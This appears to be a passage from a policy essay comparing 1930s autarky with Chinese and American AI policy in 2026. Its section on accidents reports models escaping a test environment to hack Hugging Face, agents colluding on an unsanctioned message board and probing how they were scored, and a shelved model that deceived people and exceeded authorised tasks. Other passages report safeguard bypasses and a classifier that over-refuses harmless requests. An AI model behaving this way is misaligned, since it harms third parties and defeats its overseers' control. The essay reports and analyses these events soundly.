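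China's legislature approved the current five-year plan, which covers 2026 to 2030, on 12 March 2026 (Congressional Research Service, *China’s 15th Five-Year Plan*, 2026). In EUCLERA's translation, *Outline of the 15th Five-Year Plan (2026-2030)*, the government promises "unconventional measures" for breakthroughs in integrated circuits, machine tools, basic software and several other fields. It also says it will buy more home-developed products and encourage public bodies to buy or lease computing power. But it says the market should decide how resources are used, and it invites foreign investors and researchers.

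Trivium China's *What China’s 15th Five-Year Plan says about AGI, chips, and self-reliance* translates the key phrase as "extraordinary measures" and notes that the plan never defines it. An article in the Central Party School's journal explained it by citing American and European chip laws, which include subsidies and local-content rules. No document published with the plan explicitly requires Chinese products to replace foreign ones across the board. On paper, the policy requires much less than Hitler's memorandum did and is closer to what Guarneri described in Italy in 1938. However, published plans are weak evidence of what officials tell companies in private.

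### Two governments restricting the same chips

The United States began restricting sales of advanced AI chips to China in 2022. Nvidia then designed weaker chips, such as the H20, to stay within the limits. Washington blocked the H20 too in April 2025 but lifted the block that summer. The American commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, said the aim was to get Chinese developers "addicted" to American technology. According to Phenomenal World's *Great Power Antinomies* (2025), the remark angered Chinese officials, who told developers not to buy the H20. A few weeks later China's internet regulator banned purchases of Nvidia chips.

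The ban cannot have held completely. China Money Network's *China’s Struggle to Reduce Dependency on Nvidia Amid AI Chip Shortage* (2026) reports that a year later Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent were buying Nvidia's workstation chips, which suit simpler AI work. Chinese companies had reportedly ordered more than two million of the next model, while regulators examined whether they needed them.

In 2026 Washington allowed sales of a better chip, the H200, in return for 25 per cent of the revenue. This time Beijing hesitated. *Jensen Huang is back* (Kok, Yew and Ng, 2026) cites a Reuters report that Beijing had withheld approval for about 600,000 H200s waiting to enter from Hong Kong. Nvidia has since stopped shipping them, although it holds some American licences.

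Chinese developers also rented Nvidia chips in foreign data centres. Tencent, for example, leased 100,000 in Southeast Asia from the American company Oracle. Such rentals supplied roughly 30 per cent of the computing power available to Chinese firms until 19 November 2026, when a new American rule required data centres outside the United States to have a licence to serve Chinese clients on a large scale.

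This makes China a less clear case of self-sufficiency than German rubber. Foreign plantations would have sold Germany all the natural rubber it could pay for, but the German government's own controls kept most of it out. China is more like Franco's Spain, where foreign restrictions and government policy both limited imports, so their effects are hard to separate.

### How many chips, and how good

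Chinese chip makers more than doubled their output of AI chips in 2026. China Money Network puts the year's supply at about 3.5 million chips, including around a million that Chinese companies had made abroad, and demand at more than five million. Chips made inside China could therefore meet at most half the demand.

Li (2026), in *China's AI chip share tops 50%, but Nvidia still rules frontier training*, reported in July that domestic brands had passed half of China's AI chip market. A year earlier, Nvidia alone had 55 per cent, according to an analyst quoted by Kok and colleagues. Part of the rise in domestic share comes from falling imports, as with Italian coal in 1936, but Chinese output also doubled, so much of the gain is real.

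However, Huawei's chips were less powerful than Nvidia's in July 2025. Blablová and Rahman (2025), in *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, found that the best one available, the Ascend 910C, did about a third as many calculations per second as Nvidia's best, the B200. Huawei's system for linking chips also had less than half the bandwidth of Nvidia's, which matters because thousands of chips must exchange data constantly during training. Both companies have announced newer chips since.

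Chinese chips are also expensive to make. At SMIC, the country's leading chip manufacturer, reportedly fewer than half of the advanced chips on a silicon wafer worked, against 90 per cent at Taiwan's TSMC. If a wafer cost both companies the same, each working chip would cost SMIC at least 1.8 times as much. Blablová and Rahman expect that the state will have to make up some of the difference, much as Germany did for synthetic petrol.

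Money alone cannot quickly relieve the chip shortage. By November 2026 SMIC was running at 98 per cent of capacity, and DeepSeek, one of China's best-known AI developers, was among the buyers waiting more than a year for the latest chips.

### Training on Chinese chips

AI developers use chips in three stages. Pre-training, in which a model learns patterns from enormous amounts of data, needs the most computing power. Post-training then teaches the model to follow instructions, and inference is running the model to answer users. Chinese chips spread first in inference, the easiest stage to move to them. *Can Chinese silicon replace Nvidia?* (Shen, 2026) reviewed the field in June, when no top Chinese model was known to have been pre-trained on domestic chips.

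DeepSeek's experience helps explain why. The company had trained its R1 model on a cluster of 50,000 Nvidia chips. The authorities reportedly persuaded it to use Huawei's Ascend chips for the successor, R2. According to Tom's Hardware's *Fragmented ecosystems and limited supply*, DeepSeek then ran into unstable performance and slow connections between the chips. By September 2025, it was reportedly training some models on Huawei chips but still using Nvidia's for its largest (Taipei Times, 2025).

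DeepSeek gradually moved the rest of its work to Huawei chips. It adapted its V4 model, released in April 2026, to run on Huawei's Ascend chips (Cunningham, *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims*). In June, *Huawei chips refine DeepSeek model in leap for China's AI self-reliance* (Feng, 2026) reported that Huawei chips had been used to refine a DeepSeek model, but that Chinese chip makers still struggled with training.

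Software accounts for much of the difficulty. Developers have built their tools around CUDA, Nvidia's programming system, which is 12 years older than Huawei's equivalent. ChinaTechNews' *Beijing Wants Nvidia Out But China's AI Developers Aren't Ready* (2026) reports one researcher's estimate that moving an established operation to Huawei chips adds at least 50 per cent to a project's time and cost. Huawei has sent engineers to help large customers convert their programs.

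The government's firmest rule is a quota for publicly funded data centres. Zafar, in *NVIDIA’s GPU Software Makes Chinese Efforts To Switch To Domestic AI Chip*, cites a newspaper report that they must use at least 50 per cent domestic chips. Germany similarly created a sure market for staple fibre, which customers did not yet prefer, by ordering spinning mills to blend it into their yarn. But the German order also covered private mills, whereas a Chinese company that pays for its own data centre is outside the quota and faces only official persuasion and import approvals.

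By December 2026, however, several companies had reported pre-training large models on domestic chips. Chi and Xu (2026), in *China’s AI shifts to software-hardware synergized iteration*, list three:

- Meituan, best known for food delivery, finished training its LongCat-2.0 model in June on a cluster of 50,000 domestic chips.
- ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, confirmed that it had pre-trained its Seed-OSS models on domestic chips.
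- China Telecom trained a model with 285 billion parameters on 8,192 Huawei chips and released it in December.

Chi and Xu write for the Global Times, a state-run newspaper with an interest in reporting good news, but China Telecom also broadcast live data from its training system for three days. The state controls China Telecom, so its choice is weak evidence of what a private developer would do. The other two cases are better evidence. Together they suggest that Chinese companies can now train large models without Nvidia, but not yet that they can train their best models that way. BOFIT (2026), the Bank of Finland's institute for emerging economies, cites an estimate that Chinese models are about seven months behind the leading American ones.

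Adapting to domestic chips also affects how developers design their models. China Telecom and Huawei changed their model's structure to suit the Ascend chip's strengths, and the training system processed 15 to 30 per cent more data as a result. A model shaped around one chip is harder to move to a better one. IG Farben feared this kind of lock-in before it committed to Buna S. But Chinese developers may be able to avoid the worst of it. An open software system from the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence now connects 35 chips from 21 makers, and engineers can adapt a new model to 12 of them within a day.

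So far, these choices partly match the historical pattern. DeepSeek tried Huawei's chips earlier than it would have chosen to, much as IG Farben built plants faster than it wanted. But when the chips disappointed, the authorities evidently let DeepSeek keep using Nvidia's for its hardest work, whereas the Ruhr steelmakers who refused to smelt poor ore lost their ore fields.

### Policy, sanctions or business

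Developers might have switched to Chinese chips without pressure from Beijing. Caixin Global (2025) says American export controls spurred Huawei and the chip designer Cambricon to expand. Rui Ma, a technology analyst quoted in the Taipei Times, thinks sanctions and policy both helped but that "market realities" did most to make companies move quickly.

Beijing's influence is easiest to see where American law allowed a sale and Chinese officials discouraged it, as with the H20 in 2025 and the H200 in 2026. In July, Fortune (2026) reported a survey of 60 executives at Chinese companies, who expected Nvidia's market share to shrink as the H20 became harder to find and local firms took over. Even these cases do not fully isolate Beijing's influence, because American conditions had also complicated the H200 sales, and buyers who expect American policy to change again have a good commercial reason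 to look elsewhere.

Developers' rental of Nvidia chips in Malaysia is stronger evidence of what they wanted. They would have had little reason to rent them if they had switched to Chinese chips mainly because those had become good enough. After the November rule, Tencent warned that its next generation of models could take longer to develop, and Alibaba said it might scale back its plans for data centres. American policy would be the cause of these setbacks, though it would also push both companies towards the domestic chips that Beijing wants them to use.

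Commercial strategy matters most for the largest companies. Alibaba, Baidu and Huawei design AI chips as well as models, so each would have some reason to use its own chips even in a completely open market. An analyst at Maybank told Kok and colleagues that start-ups such as Moonshot AI and MiniMax were the most vulnerable to the shortage, because they would have to rent computing power from their rivals. Degussa was in a similar position when an official gave its competitors the permits and materials it needed. In China, though, the cause may simply be that the bigger companies invested earlier. Kam (2026), in *China’s AI Start-ups as “National Champions”*, finds that AI start-ups increasingly act as national champions too, which could eventually bring them help. It is still unclear whether Chinese officials steer scarce chips towards cooperative developers, as Hayes's account of Germany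 would lead us to expect.

The shortage has also made some developers more inventive. MiniMax's founder, Yan Junjie, gave the company's new M4 model 50 out of 100 and blamed a lack of computing power, but he said that redesigning the system had made it 55 times more efficient than two months earlier. Schkopau's managers wasted less butadiene when they could keep more of what they saved. MiniMax had a simpler reason to economise, because it could not get more chips. A better-supplied company might have found the same improvements later or not at all, so the shortage probably did some good as well as harm.

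### Safety rules and political control

The Chinese leadership has asked for both AI safety and self-reliance. At the April 2025 session Xi spoke of unprecedented risks and wanted systems to monitor the technology, give early warning and respond to emergencies. The five-year plan promises research on interpretability, the study of how models reach their outputs, and stronger systems for registering algorithms and assessing their security. It also promises to explore rules on the liability of developers, operators and users, so the government has yet to settle who should pay when a model causes harm.

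China already has some binding rules for AI developers. Since August 2023, companies that offer the public a generative AI service capable of influencing opinion have had to pass a security assessment and register their algorithms. Since September 2025, providers have also had to label AI-generated text, images and sound. Developers must meet these obligations before or when they release a product, so they cannot ignore them to meet a deadline.

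The 2023 measures require services to protect personal data and avoid discrimination, but also to uphold "core socialist values" and not to incite people against the state. A developer that employs 100 people to stop its chatbot from criticising the Communist Party is spending money on political control. That spending would count as safety investment only if the same staff and tests also prevented harm, for instance by stopping the chatbot from explaining how to make a poison. The total cost of complying with the rules therefore doesn't measure how much a company invests in safety.

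The measures also don't cover models that a company develops or uses without offering them to the public. They would not cover an agent that broke out of its test environment before release, although computer security laws might apply.

Voluntary promises cover more of these dangers. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, the Chinese developer Zhipu, now called Z.ai, joined 15 other companies in promising to publish a framework for managing the most serious risks of its models. Such a promise is useful to outsiders only if they can check whether the company delays or withholds a model that fails its own tests.

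The failure of Kimi K3's safeguards in British and American government tests is more direct evidence that satisfying Chinese content rules does not make a model safe in other ways. It cannot show that self-reliance policy caused the weakness. Moonshot AI is a young company competing with much richer ones, and it might have spent just as little on safeguards if it could have bought all the Nvidia chips it wanted.

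The chip shortage could make AI development safer or less safe. Safety tests require computing power, and a developer short of chips may prefer to use the ones it has for training. But the Maybank analyst expects new models to appear much more slowly, which would give developers and regulators more time to examine each one. To find out which effect is stronger, researchers would need to know how long Chinese developers tested comparable models before and after chips became scarce, and how much computing power those tests used.

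One feature of the system resembles Arsia, where the labour inspectors who checked the first-aid boxes also pressed for faster work. The Chinese internet regulator that registers generative AI services also banned purchases of Nvidia chips in 2025. An official there who worried about a model trained on Huawei chips might hesitate to delay it, because its release would be a success for self-reliance. That is a reason to look for weak enforcement, but it isn't evidence that enforcement has been weak. On safety as a whole, the Chinese record so far neither confirms nor contradicts the historical pattern.

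### Why developers still release their models

Leading Chinese developers publish the weights of models that are expensive to train, which looks odd under a policy of national self-reliance. They do so partly for commercial reasons. Companies behind the market leader need to attract customers, and users can run an open-weight model on their own computers without sending confidential data to its developer. Chinese models are also cheap. Chatham House's *Low-cost Chinese AI models forge ahead, even in the US* (2025) compared the price of a million tokens, the small pieces of text that a model produces, which was $2.50 for Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking and $15 for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5.

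Releasing weights also helps Chinese chip makers. CUDA is hard to leave because so many programs depend on it, and a domestic chip is of little use until popular models run well on it. When a developer publishes its weights, every chip maker can adapt its chips to the model without negotiating for access. *Chinese chipmakers, AI model companies urged to join hands* (Chen, 2026) reports that more than ten Chinese chip makers supported a new model from the developer SenseTime on the day of its release in November. In December DeepSeek published the software it uses to run its models on Huawei chips.

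In its five-year plan, the Chinese government promises to strengthen the open-source ecosystem at home and speed up the development of open-source technology worldwide. It presents this as international cooperation, and it also stands to gain influence if companies abroad build their products on Chinese models.

China contradicts the expectation that a country seeking self-sufficiency will keep its knowledge to itself. Some German knowledge also went abroad, since IG Farben's process for making synthetic rubber went to America while Germany kept out foreign rubber. But the German economics ministry tightened its control over new knowledge as war approached, whereas Chinese developers were still releasing models and software at the end of 2026.

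Chinese developers may not always give their models away. BOFIT finds that the Chinese AI industry makes weak profits because companies that do so are counting on revenue later. Investors could lose patience, or the companies could find that they no longer need free releases to win customers. The best of the German fibre newcomers left their joint research company once they had less to learn from the others. If Chinese developers have a similar motive, the most successful will be the first to keep their best models to themselves. That would be hard to distinguish from an official decision to close off Chinese AI. If weaker developers stopped sharing at the same time, while they still had something to gain from it, that would suggest an official decision.

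## The United States: government leverage over private AI developers

The American government wants more AI chips made at home, but it has little need to replace foreign models, because American companies train most of the leading ones. Its recent interventions show how private developers respond when a government has power over their contracts, exports and product launches. These interventions have mostly concerned military use and cyber security, so they cannot show what a full self-sufficiency programme would do. American companies can also sue the government and publish their complaints, which makes their side easier to follow than that of Chinese developers.

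### A share of Intel and of chip sales

On 7 August 2025 President Trump demanded that Lip-Bu Tan, the chief executive of the chip maker Intel, resign over past investments in China. Two weeks later Intel announced that the government would take 9.9 per cent of the company for $8.9 billion. The government had already awarded Intel this money to build factories and make chips for the military. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, argued that taxpayers should get shares in return.

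The government took no seat on Intel's board and agreed to vote with it on most matters, so it has less formal control than Italy's IRI had over its steelworks. But the government can buy another 5 per cent of Intel cheaply if the company gives up majority ownership of its chip-making business. This option, the clearest self-sufficiency measure in the American record, gives Intel a reason to keep its factories, which some investors had wanted it to split off.

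The same month, Nvidia and its rival AMD agreed to pay the government 15 per cent of their revenue from certain AI chips sold in China, in return for export licences. The later terms for Nvidia's H200 raised the share to 25 per cent. Officials said such sales would keep Chinese developers dependent on American technology. However, the payments give the government a financial interest in exports it restricts for security reasons, and they do not reduce any security risk the chips pose.

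### The Pentagon and Anthropic

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, had loosened its terms for national security customers but still prohibited the models' use for autonomous lethal weapons and mass surveillance of Americans. In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, told his department to require its AI contracts to allow "any lawful use". Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which summarises the later court opinion, describes a meeting on 24 February at which Hegseth gave Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, three days to accept. Anthropic refused on 26 February.

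Trump and Hegseth then designated the company a supply chain risk, ordered all federal agencies to stop using its products, and banned defence contractors from doing any business with it, even non-military business. Hegseth's department gave its staff at most 180 days to remove Claude.

The department's reasons came largely from a memorandum by Emil Michael, one of Hegseth's under secretaries. He cited Anthropic's refusal, its ability to change Claude's safeguards and weights, and an incident in which an Anthropic executive questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a secret operation abroad. Michael feared that the company might disable its software. Anthropic suggested that the incident was a misunderstanding. According to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026), the company defended its two prohibitions by arguing that AI was not yet reliable enough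 for autonomous weapons and that domestic surveillance violated fundamental rights.

### The June order and the export controls

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model that was exceptionally good at finding flaws in software and therefore useful to hackers. Trump responded on 2 June with an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. He told the National Security Agency (NSA) to use a classified test of cyber abilities to decide which systems count as "covered frontier models". Other officials were to design a voluntary framework under which developers could give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, whom the government would help to choose.

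The order justifies this on the grounds that advanced AI raises new national security questions and that the country needs to protect its computer systems and inventions. It also rules out using the framework to create a compulsory licence. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* describes the order as part of a shift from AI safety, such as making models follow human values, to AI security, such as defence against cyberattacks.

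Anthropic released two versions of a new model on 9 June. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to selected organisations for cyber defence. Three days later the Commerce Department used export controls to bar all foreign nationals from both, including Anthropic's foreign employees. The company could not check its users' nationality quickly, so it withdrew the models from everyone. Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that the government's letter gave no details of the security concern.

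9to5Mac reported that an official told Axios the department had acted because another company claimed to have bypassed the safeguards. Axios also reported that the administration had earlier tried and failed to stop the release. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the claim came from Amazon researchers, who had got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code exploiting one of them. Sobhan (2026) reports in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* that the administration also had a wider concern that military or intelligence agencies in countries such as China and Russia could misuse the most advanced models.

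The department lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. In a letter that Reuters saw, Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had agreed to look for and fix security risks, work with the government on rules for current and future models, and report malicious activity. He reserved the right to reimpose the controls if the company broke its commitments.

### GPT-5.6 and de facto licensing

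While Fable 5 was offline, two White House offices asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) describes this as the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch. The offices cited security concerns and were still working out how to test new models. On 26 June OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to around 20 companies. Axios reported on 8 July that the administration had cleared a general release.

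In *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, Adam Conner of the left-leaning Center for American Progress argues that no single step created a licensing regime, but that the steps together amount to one. The government now influences the standards a model must meet, who gets it early and when the public can have it. In *The Many Open Questions*, published by Lawfare in October 2026, Conner points out that outsiders still did not know which models the framework covered. Some conservatives agree about the licensing. In the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026), a critic who had called the order an involuntary preapproval regime from the start considers the treatment of Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 proof of it.

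"Licensing" fairly describes what happened to these two companies in June, since neither could sell its best model freely until officials agreed. But a normal licensing system has published criteria and a way to appeal. A legal critique in Just Security predicted that courts would quickly stop any compulsory scheme without a basis in statute. The administration avoided that test by using existing export law against one company and making an informal request to the other.

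### Which developers changed their plans

The GPT-5.6 launch is the best evidence that government pressure changed a developer's plans. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the company had planned an open launch but was limiting it at the government's request. OpenAI called the restriction a short-term step that it did not want to become the normal process, and said it had chosen the strongest path to wider availability. Historians of German industry rarely have such a direct statement of what a company would have done without government pressure.

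OpenAI's reasons for agreeing are less clear. Fortune (2026) notes that the company described its decision as voluntary, in contrast to Anthropic's. Conner thinks OpenAI had learned from Anthropic's experience two weeks earlier. The timing fits, but OpenAI may also have wanted to avoid responsibility for a cyberattack. Buchheim and Scherner would probably count the decision as free, and Hayes would ask whether OpenAI would have made it without Anthropic's example.

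Anthropic kept its two prohibitions despite the threat to its government business, but in June it gave the government much of what officials wanted. The company agreed to provide earlier access to its models, assign staff to work with government testers and reserve computing power for the testers. Some of this extended cooperation that was nearly two years old, so the export controls did not cause all of it. The controls also threatened the company more seriously than the Pentagon had, because they cut every customer off from its best product at once.

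Anthropic had more to lose by refusing the Pentagon because a rival was willing to supply it. OpenAI signed its own contract for the Pentagon's classified systems within about a day of the government's move against Anthropic. OpenAI did not necessarily sign out of fear, since the contract was worth having anyway. But because more than one company made suitable models, the Pentagon could punish one supplier without losing access to advanced AI. German officials similarly had more power over a firm when a competitor was ready to take its place.

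Officials also treated Anthropic's competitors differently in June. Lawfare reported that the government had no plans to impose similar controls on models with comparable cyber abilities, and that Hegseth celebrated the action against Anthropic. *Concerning macrostrategic implications of Fable 5 export controls*, a forum post, argues that the government had singled out the company that spoke most openly about the dangers of its own model. If developers conclude that such openness invites government action, they will say less about what their models can do. They have not stopped making disclosures so far, and OpenAI disclosed a serious incident of its own in July.

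### Courts, investors and Congress

Hegseth designated Anthropic a risk under two laws, and the company challenged both designations in court. On 26 March, about a month after Trump and Hegseth acted, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco temporarily blocked both the government-wide ban and the order to contractors. In August she ruled against both measures again and set aside one designation. She found that the administration had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its views on AI safety. She described the record the government submitted to justify its actions as "slim" (US District Court for the Northern District of California, *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment*, 2026).

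On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. Under a 2018 law, a supply chain risk exists if anyone might "manipulate" a product to deny its function. The majority decided that the manipulation need not have a bad motive. Anthropic said it could not turn Claude off remotely. The judges answered that the company shapes Claude's behaviour through training, and that the Pentagon would need new versions. They also found that the government had excluded the company for refusing a contract term rather than for its opinions.

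Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She read "manipulate" to mean deliberate subversion and deception, which would not cover a supplier that openly enforces restrictions on how customers use its product. She warned that any company that replaced Anthropic would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same designation.

An independent court limited what the government could do and issued its first order quickly. But the second designation remains in force, and the appeals could take years. Anthropic estimates its lost business in the billions of dollars, though it has an incentive to give a high figure. A company with less money might have accepted the contract term instead.

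The two companies most involved, Intel and Anthropic, seem to have still been able to raise money. Nvidia agreed to invest $5 billion in Intel less than a month after the government took its stake, although Nvidia also wanted to develop products with Intel. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic filed confidentially in June to sell shares to the public, and it filed publicly in October. These steps do not show how government intervention affected either company's value.

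PYMNTS's *Tech Companies Scramble to Respond to Shifting White House AI Policies* (2026) reports that some people in the AI industry who had bet on Trump's hands-off approach were longing in June for stricter rules like President Biden's. Strict rules known in advance can be easier to plan for than mild ones that officials may change after a launch.

Congress had passed no frontier AI law by early December 2026, when the AI newsletter Transformer described three major proposals. All would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models, without overriding stronger state laws. They differ in what they would ask of developers:

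- The FRONTIER Act, from Representative Lori Trahan, would set no binding federal safety standards in its revised form.
- The MONITOR Act, from Senator Adam Schiff, would require approval before the release of an advanced model.
- The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for harm that their models' unintended actions do to others. It would also let the government limit how fast capabilities grow, but most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

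A regulator with a legal basis could give developers more certainty than a letter sent late on a Friday afternoon. But the Commerce Department also holds the Intel shares and licenses chip exports, so it has aims besides protecting people, as the labour inspectors at Arsia did. Congress could reduce this problem by giving the regulator its own budget and a head the commerce secretary could not dismiss.

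### When the state asks for more safety

The June export controls probably made Fable 5 slightly safer. Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that detects and blocks dangerous requests, and found that it stopped Amazon's technique in over 99 per cent of cases. But every model Anthropic tested, including its much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same exploit. Blocking it in Fable 5 therefore removed little danger, and the classifier also rejects more harmless programming requests. The promise of earlier and better-equipped government testing may matter more, if the company and the government keep it.

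The "race" argument seems to have shortened government testers' access to each model by as much as two months. In July 2025 Trump promised to do "whatever it takes" to lead the world in AI, as CIO Dive reported. Arnold & Porter's *New Executive Order Marks a Shift Toward Hands-On AI Oversight* (2026) describes an earlier draft of the June order that would reportedly have asked for up to 90 days of government access. The White House pulled that draft on 21 May, after Trump reportedly worried that it would hold American companies back against Chinese competitors. The final order allowed up to 30 days.

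That is more direct evidence of a link between national competition and testing time than anything in the Chinese record so far. The argument for speed still has some merit, because delaying a model that finds software flaws also keeps it from people who want to fix them. The administration also did not always put speed first. Three weeks after the White House withdrew the longer draft, the administration took the country's most capable public model off the market.

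In the Pentagon dispute, the two sides disagreed about what safety required. Anthropic thought it was unsafe to let an unreliable model control weapons, while the appeals court took seriously Hegseth's fear that a model with too many restrictions could shut down and cause a military operation to fail. Both dangers are plausible. Testing could help establish how reliable a model is, but it cannot settle whether a government should use the model for mass surveillance.

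### Accidents and restraint without a mandate

Private competition can cause AI accidents without any self-sufficiency policy, just as it caused the accident at the Gresford coal mine. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing several of its most capable models with reduced safeguards in what it believed was an isolated environment. The models obtained credentials, found a previously unknown vulnerability and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Meta reported in August that its AI had hacked another company.

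Woodward and Rogoyski blame OpenAI for weak containment and for reducing the safeguards, and reject the common description of the models as having "gone rogue". They think the models followed OpenAI's instructions to find complex routes through a computer system. Their argument about OpenAI's responsibility is persuasive, but their account of the models' behaviour is incomplete. The independent evaluator METR found in August that about 1,200 supposedly isolated AI agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board and that about 700 had joined the attack. The agents seemed to be trying mainly to learn how OpenAI scored the test.

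A government review before public release might not have prevented the break-in, because it happened during testing. Woodward and Rogoyski similarly criticise current regulation for concentrating on the terms of release and neglecting how developers contain and deploy their models.

OpenAI also showed restraint. It paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. In the same month it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which was due for release in October, because the model fell short in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model deceived people more and had trouble staying within authorised tasks. Giving up a launch for this reason is safety investment in the strict sense, and OpenAI did it while competing with Anthropic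 and Google.

These decisions are an imperfect baseline because OpenAI was already under some government pressure. Officials had restricted two companies' models, and OpenAI had reason to expect legal trouble over the July break-in. California did sue in November, alleging that better safeguards could have prevented the attack. But no official had set OpenAI a deadline for delivering GPT-6.1. Under a national programme with a deadline, shelving the model would also have meant disappointing the government, which OpenAI might have found much harder than disappointing its customers.

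### What the government keeps secret

The administration reportedly completed its voluntary framework in early August but did not publish it, and in November was still refusing to release information about it. The NSA's test is classified, so a developer may not know in advance whether its model will count as a covered model. The law firm Paul, Weiss expects that the public may never see the benchmarks. Another law firm, Steptoe, notes that the list of companies with early access to GPT-5.6 was not public and that nobody could apply to join it.

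The government could publish who decides, how long a decision takes and how a company can challenge it, while keeping the cyber test questions secret. Publishing the questions could give hackers ideas, and developers could train their models to pass the test.

Secrecy about the framework could also affect cooperation with other countries. Conner asks whether the framework prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments. Britain's AI Security Institute helped to test Fable 5's safeguards before its launch, so a ban on sharing would remove an experienced group of testers. The June controls had already shut out Anthropic's foreign employees, though only for about two and a half weeks.

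Developers still publish a good deal. Anthropic explained how Fable 5's safeguards work and where they fail, and invited outside researchers to report ways of bypassing them. It is also working with Amazon, Microsoft and Google on a common scale for rating how serious a bypass is. The scale would measure what an attacker gains, how many kinds of attack the bypass helps with, how easy it is to use and how easily others could discover it.

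Companies can also be secretive without state pressure. Anthropic launched Fable 5 without telling users when some of its safeguards were operating, and apologised only after researchers complained. After the summer's break-ins, Mackenzie Arnold of the research institute LawAI said voluntary reports from AI companies were insufficient and called for compulsory incident reporting, with powers to investigate. Anthropic has also promised to give the government its reports on misuse before publishing them. This gives officials time to respond to a threat, but it would also give them a chance to press for changes.

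### How closely the state should direct developers

People who want closer direction argue that a government cannot depend on a supplier with a veto. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, a statement from the pro-Trump America First Policy Institute, accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but objects to a supplier of critical military AI keeping control over its lawful uses. This is a good argument for ending a contract and for excluding Claude from systems that soldiers depend on, but a much weaker one for stopping contractors from using Claude in work unrelated to the military.

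Others want the state to have firm powers over safety. Olaizola Rosenblat (2026), in *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, thinks the June order contains the basis of a workable system but should have been compulsory. Even while protesting against the June directive, Anthropic said the government should be able to block unsafe models through a fair and transparent process set out in law. Graylin and Rosenwasser also favour regulation at home, but they doubt that export controls can stop advanced AI from spreading.

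The James Madison Institute fears that officials could demand concessions in return for approval. A developer earns nothing from a finished model until its release, so a government that controls the release can ask for concessions. The first ones might serve the public, but later ones could restrict a model's output. The concessions known so far, such as early testing and reports of malicious activity, do serve the public. But Lutnick kept the power to reimpose the controls, and because the framework is unpublished, outsiders would struggle to find out if his department began to ask for something else.

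## Which effects came from fascism, and where modern states differ

The United States is a democracy with independent courts, yet its officials restricted two companies' AI models in June 2026. A state can therefore put heavy pressure on private developers without being fascist, but some of what happened in the 1930s may still have depended on fascism. Germany and Italy combined dictatorship, state direction of industry, a drive for self-sufficiency and preparation for war. Franco's Spain shared the first three and justified much of its programme on grounds of defence. Because these conditions occurred together, a single case is not enough to tell which of them caused a particular effect.

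Comparisons with countries that lacked one or more of the conditions can help show which effects came from fascism. If an effect also appears in a democracy, it does not require a dictatorship, though a dictatorship may make it worse.

| Case | Dictatorship | Mostly private firms | Self-sufficiency drive | Preparation for war |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nazi Germany, 1933–39 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
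| Soviet Union, 1928–37 | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| French computers, 1966–75 | No | Yes | Yes | Nuclear weapons only |
| Brazilian microcomputers, to 1990 | Until 1985 | Yes | Yes | Not mainly |
| East German microchips, 1977–89 | Yes | No | Yes | Not mainly |
| American military computing in the Cold War | No | Yes | No | Yes |

All six cases involved some state direction, so they cannot show what happens without it. They also differ in wealth, period and technology. They are therefore better for ruling out causes than for measuring the strength of each cause.

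### Soviet planning, without private owners

The Soviet Union resembled Nazi Germany in most of these respects but had almost no private firms. Temin compared the two countries' 1930s economies and concluded that this difference mattered little in the short run.

The German and Soviet governments both fixed prices, so managers could not use prices or profits to decide what to produce. Officials set quotas instead, which in Germany covered steel, aluminium, explosives, synthetic rubber, fuel and electricity. When a mine in the Ruhr wanted to expand in 1937, officials issued a standard form stating how much steel it could buy and what type. The form included a warning that acquiring materials for any purpose outside the Four-Year Plan counted as economic sabotage, for which a manager could be sent to a concentration camp or put to death. Soviet enterprises received their capital almost free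 and asked for as much as they could handle. Planners expected this and routinely cut the requests by 30 or 40 per cent.

The German and Soviet economies also became more alike. In 1928 consumption made up 69 per cent of national output in Germany and 83 per cent in the Soviet Union. By 1937 the shares were 56 and 61 per cent, with investment at 23 and 21 per cent and government services, including defence, at 20 and 18 per cent. Temin infers that the planners had similar aims, above all military strength. Between 1935 and 1939 Germany produced munitions worth an average of $2.4 billion a year in 1944 prices, compared with $1.6 billion in the Soviet Union and $0.5 billion in Britain. The close match in the German and Soviet shares may be partly luck, because the two countries' statistics use the prices of different years, but the gap in munitions between Britain and the other two is too large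 to dismiss as luck.

Temin also asks why these governments used coercion instead of taxing consumers and subsidising arms. One reason is that firms may not respond to a price as expected, so ordering a quantity is safer when a shortage would be disastrous. The other is that the taxes would have been heavy enough to provoke resistance, which the state would have had to put down by force.

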